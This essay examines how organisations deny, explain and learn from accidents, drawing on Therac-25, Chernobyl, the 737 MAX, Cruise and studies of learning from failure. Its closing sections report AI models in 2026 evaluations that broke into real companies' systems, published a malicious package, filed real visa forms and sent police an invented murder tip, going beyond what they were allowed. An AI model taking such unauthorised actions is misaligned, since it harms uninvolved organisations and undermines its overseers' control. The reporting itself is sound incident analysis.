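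### How denial spreads through a group

A person's excuse may not last long if colleagues keep challenging it. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) used a mathematical model to work out when colleagues will adopt it instead.

In Bénabou's model, people who share a project receive bad news about it. They care about the final result and about how they feel while they wait for it. Each can face the news and live with the dread, or deny it by forgetting it or explaining it away. Denial removes the dread but leads to worse decisions, which affect everyone else. One person's denial makes others more likely to deny the news if it harms them, and less likely if it helps them. If a colleague's denial worsens my prospects, the truth becomes more painful to face, so I am more tempted to deny it too.

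For example, Ana and Ben each run half of a company, and both receive a report that its AI system is unsafe. If both act on the report, each will eventually lose 4 points of wellbeing. If Ben ignores it and keeps expanding the system, Ana will lose 10. If Ana faces the report, she also feels dread equal to the loss she expects. If she denies it, she avoids the dread but loses 5 more points through her own bad decisions.

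| | Ana faces the report | Ana denies the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ben faces it | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Ben denies it | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Ana and Ben each do better by responding to the report as the other does, whether that means facing it or denying it. They can therefore settle into realism, losing 8 each, or into denial, losing 15 each. Neither has lied to the other, and in denial neither gains by facing the facts alone.

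Now suppose that Ben's optimism helps, because it keeps him working on a repair that really could succeed. Ana will lose only 3 points if he denies the report, but 7 if he faces it and gives up. When he is in denial, denying the report herself would spare her 3 points of dread but do her 5 points of harm, so she can face it, and his denial does not spread to her.

Penalties can make sincere denial worse. With the original numbers, if a regulator fines the company after any accident, Ana loses 2 more points whatever she does. Even if Ben faces the report, she now loses 12 points by facing it and 11 by denying it, so she denies it. A 7-point penalty for ignoring a report has the opposite effect. She then loses 16 points by denying it instead of 9 if Ben is realistic, and 22 instead of 15 if he isn't, so she faces the report in both cases.

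This assumes that Ana responds to a penalty for something she doesn't think she is doing. A regulator would do better to penalise something she cannot reinterpret, such as leaving a safety report unanswered for ten days.

Denial also spreads down a hierarchy. A chief executive's decisions usually affect her staff more than theirs affect her, so Bénabou concludes that subordinates will tend to take their beliefs from the leader. Something similar could happen between rival AI developers. If one dismisses a danger and speeds up, the danger grows for everybody, which makes it more frightening for staff at the others to take seriously. The model can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

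### Being answerable before and after

Accountability, which people often propose as the cure for excuses, can also produce more of them, according to *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about how they decided than about how things turned out. They must not know what the audience already thinks, or they tend to say what it wants to hear.

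Once people have committed themselves, having to explain a decision mostly makes them defend it. Even a small delay in telling people that they will have to explain themselves can matter. Kunda describes a simulated murder trial in which Tetlock told some participants that they would have to justify their judgments of guilt. Those who knew this beforehand were less swayed by the evidence they saw first. Those who learned it after seeing the evidence, but before giving a judgment, did no better than people who never had to justify anything.

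Accountability can also make careful people worse at some tasks. In another experiment that Kunda reports, participants who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details. Asking people to be accurate has failed to remove some biases, including hindsight bias.

People see a near-miss differently depending on what they are accountable for. Markman and Tetlock, in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, compared participants accountable only for their results with participants accountable for how they made their decisions. The second group distinguished more sharply between a clear win and a win they had nearly lost. A manager whose bonus depends only on having no accidents has little reason to make that distinction.

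Most of the helpful conditions are gone by the time an accident investigation begins. The staff have already made their decisions and can easily guess what a plaintiff's lawyer thinks, and investigators are asking about a bad outcome. A company can create better conditions by telling its responders in advance that someone will review a random sample of alerts, including those that came to nothing, and ask how they reached each decision. On 27 June, a responder who expected such a review would have needed a reason for letting the test continue that would satisfy someone who did not yet know how it ended.

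## How official accounts assign blame, and what corrects them

An excuse does more damage once it becomes the official explanation of an accident, because regulators, insurers and other companies then act on it. The first explanation usually appears when few people have seen the evidence, and those few are often the people whose decisions are in question.

### Who writes the first account

After most accidents with complicated machines, the maker holds the design files, the test results and the earlier complaints. The operator knows only about that one event, and the injured person knows only what they experienced. A regulator can demand the maker's records, but at first it seldom knows which ones to ask for, and it needs the maker's engineers to interpret them. The maker therefore supplies most of the first explanation, even when a public body issues it.

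An official account can shift blame without containing anything false, because its writer decides where to stop tracing causes. If a technician presses the wrong key and a machine injures someone, the writer can truthfully report that the technician caused the injury or that the designers allowed one key to do it. The maker can respond to the first finding by sending out a reminder, but the second may require it to alter every machine it has sold.

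### The person nearest the controls

Operator blame means attributing an accident to the mistakes of the person at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for an accident involving an automated system and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the reactor operators at Three Mile Island and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

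Elish argues that blame can fall on an operator without anyone planning it. An operator's mistake is recent and tied to a named person, while a design decision may be spread over years of meetings. The public may also tend to blame the operator without a company's encouragement. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 participants. They described mistakes in lending decisions, such as a discriminatory rejection, and asked who was responsible. Participants held the human more responsible when that person worked with an AI teammate.

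Operators do make mistakes, and some deserve blame. A useful check is whether the same mistake would have hurt anyone on a better-designed machine.

### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, belonged to the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

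AECL's earlier models had independent hardware that stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. In the Therac-25, the company left much of this protection to software, and its 1983 safety analysis apparently ignored the possibility of software errors. A few months before the first overdose, AECL dealt with a fault involving the cursor-up key at two clinics and believed it had fixed the problem. Nobody can now establish whether that fault was connected to the accidents.

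AECL first denied that its machine could have hurt anyone. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and its engineers said no. In July the machine injured a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had made the hazard at least 100,000 times less likely.

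That figure misled other hospitals. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December, the staff ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because of the claimed improvement. AECL wrote to them in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had known about the Hamilton injury since July. AECL did not need to blame operators while it could still deny that an accident had happened.

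In March 1986 a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient in Tyler, Texas, about a hundred times his prescribed dose. Its manufacturer, AECL, suggested an electrical problem. Independent engineers found none, and the hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later, with the same operator, it overdosed another man and displayed the same unexplained message, "Malfunction 54". The second man died three weeks later, and the first died that summer.

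The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the slip and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. Part of the machine stayed set for X-rays, which need a beam some hundred times stronger. She and Hager practised until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster.

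The operator did mistype and could easily have been blamed, but a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software error in the older Therac-20, which still had its protective hardware. When a new class of students arrived and made many quick corrections, the machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week. The same kind of typing had led to the deaths of two men in Texas, where the machine lacked that hardware. The blown fuses were near-misses that nobody had recognised, and they had been happening since the centre acquired the machine.

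AECL then told hospitals to disable the cursor-up key without explaining why. The US Food and Drug Administration made it send a second letter explaining the hazard. In January 1987 a different software fault caused a fatal overdose in Yakima. On every 256th pass, a counter returned to zero and the software skipped its check of the machine's turntable position. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, but AECL agreed to fit one only after this sixth overdose.

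Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no public body ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. She and Turner relied on regulators' files and on lawsuits, in which AECL staff had to answer questions under oath. The lawsuits revealed the earlier cursor-up fault, the kind of fact that AECL had reason to hide for fear of being sued. They did not reveal everything, because one case settled before lawyers could question the person who had written the software.

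### Chernobyl, 1986 to 1992

A Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry summary by the World Nuclear Association, counts thirty deaths within weeks and attributes fifteen later deaths to thyroid cancer. Four months after the explosion, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, then helped the agency's safety advisers write its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

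The Soviet explanation was that the plant's staff had broken a series of rules during a test, in what the advisers later described as a "low probability coincidence". OpenAI used a similar phrase forty years later, a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The advisers had only the data the Soviets provided. They found the explanation plausible and did not look for others, though they warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for Western nuclear companies repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home.

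Six years later the advisers revised their conclusions in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). They now gave much more weight to the reactor's design, and to warnings that Soviet engineers had received before 1986:

- **Leningrad, 1975:** An accident at a reactor of the same type pointed to major weaknesses in the design. The staff at Chernobyl never learned its nature or causes.
- **Chernobyl, 1982:** A fuel failure in another of the plant's own reactors pointed to similar weaknesses.
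- **Ignalina, 1983:** Engineers in Lithuania discovered that the emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction it was supposed to stop.

The Ignalina fault came from the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. Each rod had graphite hanging below it. When a fully raised rod dropped into the reactor, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there briefly grew stronger. The chief designer told other plants about the effect and promised changes, but made none. Many engineers apparently thought the conditions in which it mattered would never arise. Almost all of those conditions arose at Chernobyl, where the emergency shutdown probably helped to destroy the reactor.

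Physicists in the West were the first outsiders to suspect the rods, because their calculations could not reproduce the power surge that Soviet experts had described. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987, and in the early 1990s a commission set up by the Soviet nuclear safety regulator reviewed the design and the supposed violations.

Several of the violations attributed to the Chernobyl operators turned out not to be violations. The 1986 report had relied on spoken statements by Soviet experts that a rule forbade running the reactor at very low power, but no such rule existed. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system, as the regulations allowed. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown that, according to the 1986 report, would have saved the reactor, but the plant's procedures called for blocking it, and the shutdown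 might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

The operators did break one important rule by leaving too few control rods in the reactor. But they probably did not know how few there were, because the computer that calculated the number was about fifty metres from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes. Nobody had taught them that the limit mattered for an emergency shutdown.

The advisers still thought it reprehensible that the operating staff had changed the test on the spot, instead of stopping, when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, rejected parts of the revised account too, in a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International. He was defending himself, but he had told the IAEA about what he considered a technical error as early as 1987.

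Between the two reports, the harm fell mainly on the staff. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each. The other reactors of the same type became safer in the meantime. Soviet engineers started work on faster shutdown systems and other design changes soon after the accident, while the official account still blamed the operators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019

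Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall.

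Boeing dismissed its staff's concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Unions for American and Southwest pilots told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) that their members did not know the system could force a dive.

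The same Lion Air plane also had a near-miss the night before the crash. MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down, and the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Lion Air put the plane back into service the next morning.

After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that reminded them of the existing procedure for a runaway tail motor but did not mention MCAS. It described MCAS to them a few days later. When Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings, Boeing stressed that the previous night's crew had used the procedure successfully. Boeing was treating the near-miss as proof that the plane was safe in competent hands, although that crew had an extra pilot with no other duties.

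In December 2018, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the Boeing 737 MAX could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee later criticised the agency for letting the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA was counting on the software being ready before the next crash, which was likely by its own estimate.

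The crash in Ethiopia ended that. Investigators found that the pilots had cut power to the tail motor, as the bulletin advised, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Other countries grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data showed that the two flights had behaved alike.

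Boeing's chief executive was still saying in April 2019 that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. The House committee finished its investigation in September 2020. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) summarised its conclusions as sweeping engineering failures, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and some Republicans gave more weight to pilot error. American accident investigators also complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. These objections have some merit, but a procedure is a weak safeguard if only an unusually good crew can make it work.

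### The Cruise collision, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Cruise had designed its software to pull over after a collision, so the taxi then moved towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres.

In August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. There is little public evidence that anyone at Cruise had foreseen the dragging, though its engineers might have asked what the car would do with a person underneath it.

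Cruise truthfully told journalists that the human driver had caused the collision and that its own car had braked hard. But the video it showed them ended before its car dragged the pedestrian, and its first reports to federal regulators left the dragging out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found that more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. At those meetings, Cruise staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof of a plan to deceive.

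California's regulators learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they behave after a crash. It later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to federal and state authorities, and in November 2024 admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Losing its permits and the trust of officials cost Cruise far more than the penalties. The chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

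Of the four companies and governments, Cruise had the best excuse, because someone else caused the original collision. A frank report would have embarrassed the company and might have led to a recall, but Cruise would probably have kept more of its regulators' trust.

### What the corrections had in common

| Case | Known beforehand | First account | What forced the correction | Time to correction | Harm in between |
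|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | AECL had removed hardware protection and left software out of its safety analysis | The machine could not cause an overdose | A hospital physicist reproduced the fault | Ten months | Four more overdoses, two of them fatal; another death in 1987 from a different fault |
| Chernobyl | Accidents in 1975 and 1982; rod fault found in 1983 | Operators broke the rules | Western calculations, then a Soviet commission | One year for the rod fault, six for the official revision | Prison sentences for staff; no second explosion |
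| Boeing 737 MAX | Staff concerns, a bad simulator test, a near-miss the night before | Pilots had a procedure that worked | A second crash and satellite data | Under five months to the grounding, nearly two years to the House report | 157 deaths |
| Cruise | Earlier collisions, but no known case of dragging | A human driver caused it, and the taxi braked | Another agency told the state regulator | Three weeks to the suspension, thirteen months to the admission | No known repeat |

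In each case, someone could check the first account against evidence its author did not control. Hager had the machine itself, the Western physicists had their own models of the reactor, aviation regulators had satellite tracks, and California officials eventually had the whole video. Reviewers of OpenAI's breach had less evidence than Hager because they could not run the main model.

Evidence from a single event was often not enough. Hager suspected the machine only after the second man in Tyler reported a burn, and regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash. AECL had told each hospital that it knew of no other injuries, which kept the hospitals from noticing the pattern. One reason to pool reports of AI incidents is that each of a developer's customers may see one strange event and accept the same reassurance.

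An organization's repairs can also contradict its explanation. Soviet engineers redesigned the shutdown system while a court was jailing operators, and Boeing was rewriting MCAS while it pointed to the pilots' procedure. Such repairs are limited evidence of a design fault, because a careful organization may improve a sound design, but it is reasonable to ask why a company that blamed its users then changed the product.

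Four cases chosen because people know the first account was wrong cannot show how often first accounts are wrong. Among 1,000 accidents, the public would hear of 25 corrections if 5% of first accounts were badly wrong and half of those were corrected, but also if 50% were badly wrong and only one in twenty of those was corrected. Finding the true rate would require thoroughly investigating a random sample of accidents and comparing the results with what the companies and officials first said.

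### Who answers for harm done by AI

The AI Incident Database is the closest thing to a broad sample of AI incidents, although it draws on news coverage rather than random selection. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Then they read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded at least one response.

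The editors wanted official statements from the responsible companies that other developers could learn from. Of the 163 reports they labelled as responses, only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or by the organisation using the system. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, or remarks that companies made when journalists or regulators asked. The companies' remarks often blamed a supplier or the user. For example, when a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said hospitals could adjust it.

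Even the five official responses taught other developers little. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. In all five, the companies promised to learn or improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. The responses meet almost none of the conditions for a safety update.

Knowing whom to hold responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and used the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. Most of those responses came from people demanding new laws, so the high share reflects public anger rather than company candour.

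Responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay offended users, but launched a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on only a handful of cases. The database also relies heavily on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, and its editors began to label responses only in 2023. Companies may have published explanations that nobody submitted to it.

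Journalists usually focus on the human driver after a crash involving automated driving, but the database includes an exception. When Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system at all. Repeated crashes of the same kind are harder to attribute to one driver's carelessness, so people look at the car.

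In Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, the proposal is to treat public blame as evidence about what failed. People who blame an AI system are wrong to hold it morally responsible, because it cannot intend harm or make amends, but their complaints may still point to the people who are. Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint:

- **Ignorance:** People say they don't understand how the system reached its decision, which suggests that the developer explained too little.
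- **Diminished control:** People say the system overruled them or they could not intervene, which suggests that an organisation gave it too much authority.
- **Condemnation:** People say the system did something it should never do, which suggests that its design or use broke a shared moral or safety standard.

This opinion article presents no data of its own. Someone could test its idea by sorting the complaints people made after a set of AI failures, before any investigation had reported, and checking whether they matched what investigators later found. Some complaints would surely mislead. A patient whose treatment was refused by an insurer's algorithm might complain about not understanding the decision, when the real problem is that the insurer lets the algorithm overrule doctors.

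Complaints are most informative when people make them from their own experience, before they have heard the company's explanation. Five of the six Therac-25 patients reported a burning or shock-like sensation during or just after treatment. They were right, although engineers told the patients' hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the Cruise collision, by contrast, members of the public who saw only the shortened video had good reason to blame the driver who fled, so their reactions could not reveal that the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian.

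## Whether organisations become safer after failures

An accurate account of an accident improves safety only if somebody acts on it. To find out whether organisations do act, researchers have examined whether those with more past failures have fewer later accidents.

### Learning curves for failure

The method comes from factories, where the cost of making each unit tends to fall as workers gain experience. Researchers who study accidents split that experience into successes and failures to see which teaches more. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, did this for organisations that launch rockets into orbit. In its simplest form, the calculation is a regression:

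chance that the next launch fails = *a* + *b* × (earlier successes) + *c* × (earlier failures) + other factors

Researchers choose the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the record. If *c*, the coefficient on past failures, is −0.02, each additional past failure goes with a chance of failure on the next launch that is 2 percentage points lower, when the number of past successes is the same. A negative *b* would mean that past successes go with a lower chance of failure too. The other factors usually include the year, so that researchers don't mistake better technology for learning.

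Rocket launches are useful for studying how organisations learn from failure because a failed launch is hard to conceal, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and lost what they learned from failures more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and their prior experience.

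### Random failures that look like learning

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that this regression can produce strong evidence of learning when none has occurred.

Suppose an organisation launches twelve rockets and never improves, so each launch has the same one-in-four chance of failure. The fourth, eighth and twelfth happen to fail.

| Launches | Earlier failures | Earlier successes | Results |
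|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | three successes, then a failure |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | three successes, then a failure |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | three successes, then a failure |

In each row, the failure comes when the number of earlier successes is highest. This has to happen, because a new failure always ends the row. Earlier successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. But successes pile up over the years while the failure rate stays the same, so the formula can fit the record only if earlier failures seem to make failure less likely. The best fit to these twelve launches is:

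chance of failure = −0.2 + 0.3 × (earlier successes) − 0.9 × (earlier failures)

Read literally, each failure cuts the chance of another by 90 percentage points, although the true chance was 25% throughout.

I chose evenly spaced failures to keep the sums simple, and they exaggerate the effect.

Bennett and Snyder used randomly generated records instead. In a record of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, every earlier failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, and the result was statistically significant by the usual test. That test is unreliable here because it doesn't allow for the way the running totals drift over time. Across many random records, it gave significant results closer to half the time, rather than the 5% expected by chance.

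They then ran the regression on 41,704 American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. Each earlier death at a transplant centre seemed to lower the next patient's risk by about 0.17 percentage points, a large effect given an average risk of 1.18%. But when they randomly reassigned the deaths among the same patients, each one seemed to lower the risk by 0.35 points, about twice as much.

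To test for learning from failure, Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only the failures among the last few cases. In simulations, this method detected no learning when there was none and estimated it correctly when there was some. Applied to more than 111,000 transplants, it gave no direct evidence of learning. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 points higher, and earlier deaths made no clear difference. The higher risk might reflect a temporary problem at a centre, such as an exhausted team. The method would miss a lesson that took a year to put into practice.

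Madsen and Desai's result is very vulnerable to this criticism, because they used running totals of successes and failures and found the pattern that the flaw produces. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launch data, and they note that other adjustments in such studies may reduce the problem. The result is in doubt, but nobody has shown it to be wrong.

The study of Massachusetts heart surgeons used similar totals and found the opposite pattern, in which a surgeon's own failures were associated with worse results later. The flaw biases estimates in the other direction, so it can't easily explain that finding. It is also less of a problem for results about learning from others' failures. The flaw arises because the same event counts first as an outcome and then as part of the running total, and an airline's own outcomes never include another airline's crash.

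### Opportunity, motivation and ability

In a 2018 review of this research, Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet argued that learning from failure takes opportunity (information about the failure), motivation (a reason to use that information) and ability (the skill to work out the cause and fix it).

Peter Madsen's 2009 study of American coal mines found that mines became better at preventing disasters after their own disasters and after those at other mines. Everyone in an industry hears about a disaster, but they hear about a small error only if somebody reports it.

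In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had more errors on record. The most likely explanation is that nurses there were less afraid to report mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error counts, interviewed staff and found that units with more recorded errors were also more open about them. Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made. Still, a hospital that rewarded low counts would have given staff a reason not to report errors.

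Some of the accident studies have the same problem. In their 2002 study of American airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan combined accidents and incidents into one rate per 100,000 departures. Airlines can't hide a crash, but the number of minor incidents on record depends partly on who reports them.

An organisation's motivation varies with how well it thinks it is doing. Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of large American freight railways. A railway learned mostly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to its target, but less from its own experience and more from other railways' when the rate was far from the target. Bennett and Snyder's criticism applies fully only to the finding about a railway's own experience.

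The motivation to improve safety also fades. In a 2015 study, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that drug companies shifted their attention from innovation to safety after a serious error. Their attention later drifted back, which made another serious error more likely. A check on whether a company has changed is therefore more useful two years after an accident than two months after.

Blame also weakens motivation. Edmondson, quoted by Bennett and Snyder, reported that executives typically judged 2% to 5% of their organisations' failures blameworthy but said that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. She added that many failures therefore go unreported.

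An organisation's ability to learn from failures depends on how clear the causes are. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. They suggested that airlines search harder for explanations when causes vary than when a simple one, such as pilot error, is available. Specialist airlines benefited most. Variety tends to rise with the number of accidents, so the flaw Bennett and Snyder identified could explain some of the result, but probably not the difference between types of airline.

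*Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, by Schulze, Barlow and Angus, says that the good evidence of learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. It is less certain that organisations learn when they try new things and often fail, as AI developers do.

### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The instruments misleadingly indicated too much water, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about twenty minutes they noticed the open valve and blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the fuel was unharmed.

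Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood what had nearly happened. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged its fuel. He wanted the company to tell the operators of all its reactors not to shut off the pumps too early. A colleague in another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem. Staff passed the question around without answering it, and a year later the company had still not sent out the instructions.

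On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, while the reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators saw similar readings and cut back the pumps. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

The commission that President Carter set up to investigate the Three Mile Island accident found Dunn's memo and the correspondence about it. Nobody seems to have deliberately suppressed the warning. Dunn had both the opportunity and the ability to learn from the Davis-Besse incident, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got the opportunity. Because the incident ended harmlessly, it probably also seemed less urgent to people who had not done Dunn's analysis. After the accident, the nuclear industry set up a peer-review body, partly to share such lessons between plants.

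A regression on accidents would have missed all this. Davis-Besse would have counted as a successful shutdown.

### What OpenAI's rivals found

News of OpenAI's breach spread far better than news of Davis-Besse. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. By 30 July, when it published, Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

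In each test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

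All of these tests came from one outside firm, Irregular. It wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had missed the real company when they chose the fictional name. Meta also admitted that one of its models had hacked a real company during a test, and an ITPro headline attributed incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described Anthropic's incidents as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent failures. Several of the summer's incidents are therefore weaker evidence about AI developers in general than their number suggests.

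Anthropic's search is the clearest case of one AI developer learning from another's failure, and it meant looking for evidence that could be used against the company. But the company's first explanation was fairly comfortable. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped.

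On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that. It now thought the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased towards believing that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers re-ran the newest model from points in the middle of its attack, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped only by luck the first time. AI developers have an unusual ability to learn from a failure because they can re-run a model from the middle of it many times, which plane crash investigators can't do with a pilot.

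Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found the records in August while preparing files for METR, the outside evaluator, so arranging an independent review had already improved the company's own. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It gave METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and wide access to transcripts and staff, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

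Anthropic has been less forthcoming about what its staff noticed beforehand. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not said whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic volunteered more about training. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed ones. It froze changes to those environments for about a month in April, well before OpenAI's breach. Its spring security campaign also moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work, but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

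### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's August changes focused on hacking tests and training, though the company was still finding problems in other areas. It introduced a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it asked outside testers to confirm that tasks are solvable and to state what is off limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on paid data. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's website. Another model, carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions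 prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic detected it | When it told those affected | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hacking-test incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| First three hacking-test incidents | April onwards | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Visa applications | One in May, nineteen in August | By early October | By 9 October | 9 October |
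| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

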